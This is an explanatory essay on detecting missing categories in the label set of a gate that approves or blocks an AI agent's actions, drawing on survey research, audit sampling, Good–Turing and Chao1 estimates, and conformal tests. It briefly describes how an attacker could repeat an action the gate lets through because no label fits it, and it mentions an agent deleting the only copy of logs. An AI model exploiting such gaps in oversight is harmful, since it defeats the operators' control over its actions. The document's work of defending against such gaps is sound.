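For an AI agent's gate, the stored input can replace the written account. But an incident report has the advantage that someone wrote it because they noticed something wrong, whereas a gate's record contains thousands of ordinary decisions for each one that mattered. If the agent deletes the only copy of some old logs, for example, the first person to notice may be an engineer who needs them months later.

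## Estimating what is missing and revising the list

An operator who wants to find missing categories early will probably look first at how often the system returns a residual label such as "other" or "none of these". This rate is easy to measure, but it leaves out every case that fit none of the categories but received an ordinary label.

Let *m* be the share of cases that fit no label, *w* the wrong-pick rate and *a* the false-abstention rate. The share of cases that receive the residual label is

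r = m(1 − w) + (1 − m)a.

In Demir's legal test, pplx-decider had a wrong-pick rate of 56.5% and a false-abstention rate of 1.8%. Suppose a gate with these error rates handles 10,000 cases, of which 300 fit no label. It answers "none" about 305 times, which is close to the true number of misfit cases, but only about 130 of those answers are correct. The other 170 misfit cases receive ordinary labels. If the number of misfit cases doubles to 600, the count of "none" rises only to about 430. To solve the equation for *m*, an operator would first have to measure both error rates on the gate's own traffic, which requires a collection of known misfit cases.

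### When a survey leaves out the best answer

People also tend to choose from the list they are given. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Some answered in their own words, while others chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment.

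Almost 60% of the free answers fell outside the card's five options. Only 1% of the answers to the card did, so those answers alone would suggest that the list was nearly complete. The missing answers included liking the job (17.0%), pleasant work (15.4%) and working conditions (14.9%). The card also increased the share of some listed answers. With the card, 17.2% of people chose "chances for advancement", but only 1.8% mentioned promotion when they answered freely.

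Schuman and Presser then rebuilt the list from the free answers and repeated the experiment. The new options still covered only 58% of the free answers.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports a similar comparison from 2008, in which Pew asked people which issue mattered most to their vote for president. People who heard a list of five issues could still name another, but only 8% did. When Pew offered no list, 43% named an issue outside those five.

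Explicitly inviting people to name something else may not be enough either. In an experiment published in 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked people what the most important problem facing the country was. They listed four problems that only about 2% of people mentioned when asked without a list, and told respondents they could name a different one. About 60% still chose one of the four. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, concludes from other experiments that people generally ignore the chance to volunteer an answer, even if the best one isn't listed.

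These gaps don't measure misfit cases exactly, because a list can also remind people of something they believe. IntroPsych, an online psychology textbook, cites a question about what best prepares children for life. When "To think for themselves" was on the list, 61.5% of people chose it, and many of them may have meant it, but only 4.6% mentioned it unprompted. Kalton and Schuman also report indirect evidence that answers to a well-made closed question are sometimes more valid than free answers. The wording of an open question can limit the answers too. Schuman and Presser, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, recommend comparing open and closed forms systematically while developing a question.

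Making it easier to decline has had some success in surveys. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone would have heard of, 30% of people gave an opinion. Offering "no opinion" as an option cut this to 10% or less. In other experiments, first asking people whether they had an opinion typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. On a review form, human reviewers could likewise answer whether any label fits before choosing one. This might help, but a reviewer judging a database command is in a different position from someone who has never heard of a law.

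### Auditing cases with ordinary labels

An audit therefore has to include cases that the system labelled "allow" or "block", as well as those it sent to a person. Suppose a gate handles 10,000 actions a day and reviewers audit a random sample from each label:

| Gate's label | Cases a day | Cases audited | Audited cases that fit no label | Estimated misfit cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 9,400 | 1,000 | 5 | 47 |
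| Block | 300 | 200 | 10 | 15 |
| Ask human | 300 | 200 | 40 | 60 |

Misfit cases are 40 times as common under "ask human" as under "allow". Still, an auditor who saved time by reading only the "ask human" cases would miss about half of the estimated 122 misfit cases a day, including all those where the action went ahead.

The figure for "allow" is also the least certain. Finding 5 misfit cases in 1,000 is consistent with about 15 to 110 a day. Even if the auditors had found none, there could be as many as 28 a day. Auditing more "allow" cases would narrow the range, but the 1,400 cases in the table already take 93 hours at four minutes each.

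The auditors should describe each case in their own words before they see the gate's label or the list. Pew Research Center has found that people who answer closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from those questions when they later answer an open one. An auditor who has just read "allow" and "block" may well describe deleting the uncopied logs as reasonable or risky, and not mention that the logs need to be copied.

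### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

An audit finds only the kinds of case in its sample, but the number of kinds that appear just once gives some indication of how many it missed. Suppose reviewers describe 2,000 randomly chosen cases in their own words and group the descriptions by kind. They find 24 kinds that appear once, 9 that appear twice, and others that appear more often.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next case is of a kind not yet seen:

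f₁ / n = 24 / 2,000 = 1.2%.

Here *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appear once and *n* is the number of cases. The estimate works because the next case, if it comes from the same traffic, is in nearly the same position as a case removed at random from the sample. For 24 of the 2,000 cases, the removed case's kind does not appear among the other 1,999.

A rough 95% range for the estimate is 0.6% to 1.8%. At 10,000 cases a day, 1.2% means about 120 cases of kinds that the audit did not find. Many of these may still fit a label, since an unfamiliar command can be plainly safe. The same method can estimate how often unseen kinds that fit no label will appear. If 6 of the 24 kinds fit no label, the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind and fits no label is about 6 / 2,000, or 0.3%.

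The Chao1 formula, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, estimates the number of unseen kinds. With *f*₂ as the number of kinds that appear twice, it gives

f₁² / (2f₂) = 24² / (2 × 9) = 32.

The formula uses the rare kinds in the sample to estimate how rare the missing ones are. If all rare kinds were equally common and each appeared λ times on average in a sample of this size, the numbers of kinds that appear zero, one and two times would be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Here 24 kinds appeared once and 9 appeared twice, so λ/2 is 9/24, λ is 0.75, and the estimated number of unseen kinds is 24 / 0.75, or 32. If some kinds are much rarer than others, more of them will be missing, so Chao1 is a lower bound, though only on average. It also depends on small counts. With 12 kinds seen twice instead of 9, the estimate would be 24, and with 6 it would be 48.

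### Testing whether a particular case is new

The Good–Turing estimate is an average over all cases. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a test for a single new case and combines the test with conformal prediction. The resulting set of labels can include a "joker", which stands for every label not yet seen.

The software leaves out the joker only if there is enough evidence against a new kind. It measures that evidence with a *p*-value, where a low value counts against a new kind. In the simplest version, which uses only the counts, the *p*-value is

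(f₁ + 1) / (n + 1) = 25 / 2,001 ≈ 1.25%.

Suppose the operator accepts wrongly leaving out the joker in at most 1% of cases. The *p*-value is above 1%, so every set must include the joker, and its presence doesn't help a reviewer identify unusual cases.

A second version also uses the content of the case. The software learns what cases of the more common kinds look like and scores how closely each case resembles them. The *p*-value is then

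(1 + k) / (n + 1),

where *k* is the number of one-off cases that look at least as ordinary as the new one. If the new case looks more ordinary than all 24, *k* is 0 and the *p*-value is 0.05%, so the software can leave out the joker. It includes the joker when *k* is 20 or more, meaning that at least 20 of the 24 one-off cases look as ordinary as the new one or more so.

The test's result depends heavily on the error rate the operator chooses. At 2% instead of 1%, the test would rule out a new kind every time and still meet its guarantee, because the *p*-value can never exceed 1.25%. The result also depends on how the software scores a case, so the test could miss the deletion of the uncopied logs for the same reason a distance score could.

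### When the estimates fail

Like conformal prediction, these estimates require the audited cases and the next one to be exchangeable. If a change of backup software makes previously harmless deletions dangerous, the old audit's 1.2% doesn't cover them, because the audit could not have included such cases. Operators should repeat the audit after any large change in the tools, the users or the model.

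Attackers deliberately break the assumption that future traffic will resemble past traffic. Someone who discovers an action that the gate allows because no label fits it can send that action a thousand times. The share of unseen kinds of cases in last month's traffic then doesn't predict how likely the next case is to be of an unseen kind.

Even in stable conditions, a poorly chosen sample can make the estimates wrong. Agents often retry a failed action, so a sample of consecutive records may contain the same case twice. If this happened to 12 of the 24 one-off cases, the sample would have 12 kinds that appear once and 21 that appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate would fall to 0.6%, and the Chao1 estimate would fall from 32 to about 3. Auditors can avoid this by choosing cases at random over several weeks and counting a retried action once. If a sample includes extra "ask human" cases,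 as the one in the table above does, they also have to make the Good–Turing estimate separately for each label and weight the results by how common the labels are.

The result also depends on what counts as one kind. In *LabelMate*, Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, label 13,210 reports of software problems without giving it a list. It produced 8,020 different labels, and 61.77% of them appeared on only one report each. If each report had received one label, Good–Turing would put the chance of a new label on the next report at about 38%. Much of that would reflect different names for the same problem, because many of the labels overlapped or were too specific. Auditors who describe cases in their own words therefore need a written rule for merging descriptions of the same kind of case before they count, though merging too much may hide the category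 they are looking for.

### Finding and naming new categories

The simplest way to collect new categories is a free-text fallback field. dottxt, a company that makes software for structured output, recommends adding "other" to the list and requiring a short description whenever the model chooses it. Programs that handle the known categories keep working, and a person can read the descriptions and add labels for the frequent ones.

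Adding a description to "other" fixes part of the problem that cases with only that label can't be sorted later. But it collects nothing from cases that the model gives an ordinary label, and a decision model can't write the description. The system should also store the description without ever executing it, since text influenced by a hidden instruction could otherwise become a command.

Models that can write text sometimes invent labels even without a fallback field. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, trained three small models to assign topics to conversations between buyers and sellers on eBay. The list had 112 topics, but nothing confined the models to it:

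| Model size | Test examples with an unlisted label | Different unlisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 42 of 39,172 (0.11%) | 22 |
| 4 billion parameters | 54 of 39,172 (0.14%) | 17 |
| 8 billion parameters | 100 of 39,172 (0.26%) | 29 |

Most of the invented labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue". In live use, the company's software replaces common ones with the closest listed topic and discards others, so that every answer is on the list. This makes sense for the programs that use the answers, but it also removes possible evidence of a missing category. Storing the original label first would add almost no overhead. Constrained decoding would prevent the invented labels from appearing.

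The invented labels are only hints of missing topics, though, since "shipping-issue" may be a vaguer name for several topics already on the list. The 0.26% figure also doesn't estimate the share of cases that fit none of the topics, because the models had learned from thousands of examples to use the listed ones.

Clustering can search every record, whatever its label. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, is an early example. A language model summarizes each conversation, software groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy, so nobody has to write the categories beforehand. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that involve too few people, which makes it better at finding common new uses than rare ones. An operator looking for a dangerous action that occurs twice a month would still need to read individual cases.

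Johnston and colleagues had language models label old reports freely, grouped labels with similar meanings, and named each group. Models then used the resulting list of 275 labels, drawn from 30 software projects, to label new reports. When the method first narrowed the list to labels from similar past reports, it chose an accurate label in 89.84% of cases. Another language model judged the accuracy, so the exact figure should be read with some caution. Narrowing the list can also exclude the right label, which makes the case a misfit even though the full list covers it.

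People who use a list can also propose additions. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes a survey in which New Yorkers repeatedly chose the better of two ideas for a greener city. The mayor's office supplied 25 ideas, and participants could submit their own, which the office had to approve before others saw them. In about four months, 1,436 people contributed 464 ideas, and 8 of the 10 most popular ideas at the end came from participants.

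Two of the officials' 25 ideas (8%) reached the top ten, compared with fewer than 2% of participants' ideas. But a closed survey limited to the officials' ideas would have missed the other eight. Reviewers of a gate could propose and compare labels in the same way, with the operator approving each label before the gate uses it. Votes would be a poor guide to rare but dangerous cases, because few reviewers will have seen one.

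### Deciding what to change

Once the candidates are listed, someone still has to decide which ones deserve a label. Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann (2013), in *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems*, proposed conditions for when to stop revising a classification. The developer should have examined all the objects or a representative sample, and the last round of revision should not have added, merged or split any category. Every category should be unique and contain at least one object. The developer also judges whether the result is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

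These conditions need some adjustment for lists that trigger actions. In the example above, auditing another 500 cases would turn up about six new kinds, so revising until a round adds nothing could take a long time. The operator can limit this rule to kinds that need a different response. A label for a rare disaster may also be worth keeping even if the sample contains no case of it.

A new label for a gate is most useful when the cases recur, the software can handle them differently, and the input contains the facts needed to recognize them. Deletions without a backup meet all three conditions if the gate receives the backup status and the program can make a copy. If the input lacks the backup status, the operator should add it before creating an "allow after copying" label, because the label alone won't help the gate recognize these cases.

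An operator should split the label "block" if some blocked agents should try another way and others should stop. Labels such as "block" and "deny" are candidates for merging if they trigger the same response and reviewers can't tell them apart. A label used only to count cases can go on the reviewers' form instead of the gate's list.

### Coding the same cases twice

Before switching to a new list, the operator can have reviewers label the same cases under both versions. Caudle and colleagues did this with the two editions of the psychiatric manual. For a gate that adds "allow after copying", the result for 1,000 cases might be:

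| Old label | New: allow | New: allow after copying | New: block | New: ask human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 930 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 940 |
| Block | 0 | 12 | 17 | 1 | 30 |
| Ask human | 3 | 10 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 933 | 30 | 19 | 18 | 1,000 |

The new label takes cases from all three old ones, including eight that the old list would have allowed without a copy. Blocked actions fall from 30 to 19, although the agents' behaviour is the same. Without this table, a manager looking at a chart of blocked actions would see a 37% improvement in the week of the change. Statisticians who compare revisions of disease codes call the ratio of the two counts, here 19/30 or 0.63, a comparability ratio. Multiplying old totals by this ratio gives a rough estimate of what the new list would have produced. The ratio is reliable only if the sample is large enough and the mix of cases has not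 changed much.

Some differences in such a table come from reviewers changing their minds. The three cases that moved from "ask human" to "allow" have nothing to do with copying. Reviewers can measure how often they change their minds by labeling some of the cases twice under the old list, some weeks apart, without seeing their earlier answers.

The gate also has to label the sample under the new list, because adding an option changes the probabilities of the old ones. The operator can use these results to reset every threshold, including the one for "allow". If 3% of cases belong under "allow after copying", reviewers would have to label about 1,900 random cases to find the 58 that Brom's calculation requires to test that label against a 95% accuracy target. Until the label has been tested, the gate can return it but act only on labels from the old list.

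Each stored decision should include the version of the list, the version of the model, and the thresholds that applied at the time. The operator should not reuse a retired label's name with a different meaning.

Changes outside the list can also break a series. When Pew Research Center moved its American surveys from telephone to the internet, some of the largest differences were on questions where people on the phone had volunteered "neither" or "don't know". In its reports, Pew flags trends that may have changed for this reason. Operators could add similar notes to their charts when they change a model, a prompt or a reviewer's form.

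### Longer lists and agreement among coders

Adding labels makes it easier for two people to disagree. Suppose two reviewers label 100 difficult cases as "allow" or "block". They both choose "allow" for 54 cases and "block" for 34, so they agree on 88%. They then split "block" into two labels, "block" and "allow after copying". If they disagree about which of these applies to 10 of the 34 cases they had both blocked, agreement falls to 78%.

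Some of this agreement is due to chance, and kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With two labels, chance agreement is 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52, so kappa is 0.75. With three, chance agreement is 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.44, and kappa falls to 0.61.

The longer list may still be better despite its lower kappa. Under the old list, the reviewers wrongly agreed on "block" for some cases where a copy was the right answer. With the new list, at least some of these files get copied. Most of the ten disagreements also do little harm, since confusing "block" with "allow after copying" delays some work but destroys no files. The longer list would look worse if splitting a label led reviewers to confuse a harmless action with a dangerous one. An operator can weight the errors under each list as the gate's decision rule does, instead of choosing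 the list with the higher agreement.

How many labels people can handle depends on the question. Pew Research Center advises four or five options at most for typical questions, especially on the telephone, where people have to remember them. But its standard question about religion has more than 12 options, and most people have no trouble with it because they only have to find an answer they already know. By analogy, reviewers can probably manage a long list of causes if each depends on a fact they can look up, such as whether a backup exists, but they will find it harder to distinguish five degrees of risk.

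Models also differ in how they cope with more labels. Kasliwal and Singh tested lists of 10 to 112 topics using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels and gives every topic equal weight:

| Number of topics | DeBERTa-V3, a conventional classifier | Generative model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
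| 112 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The conventional classifier lost about a third of its score. The generative model's score rose as the list grew to 50 topics, then fell back to where it began. Part of this pattern may come from which topics the researchers added, because some are rarer or harder than others. GPT-4o supplied the correct labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model and can't show whether any of the 112 topics were worth distinguishing.
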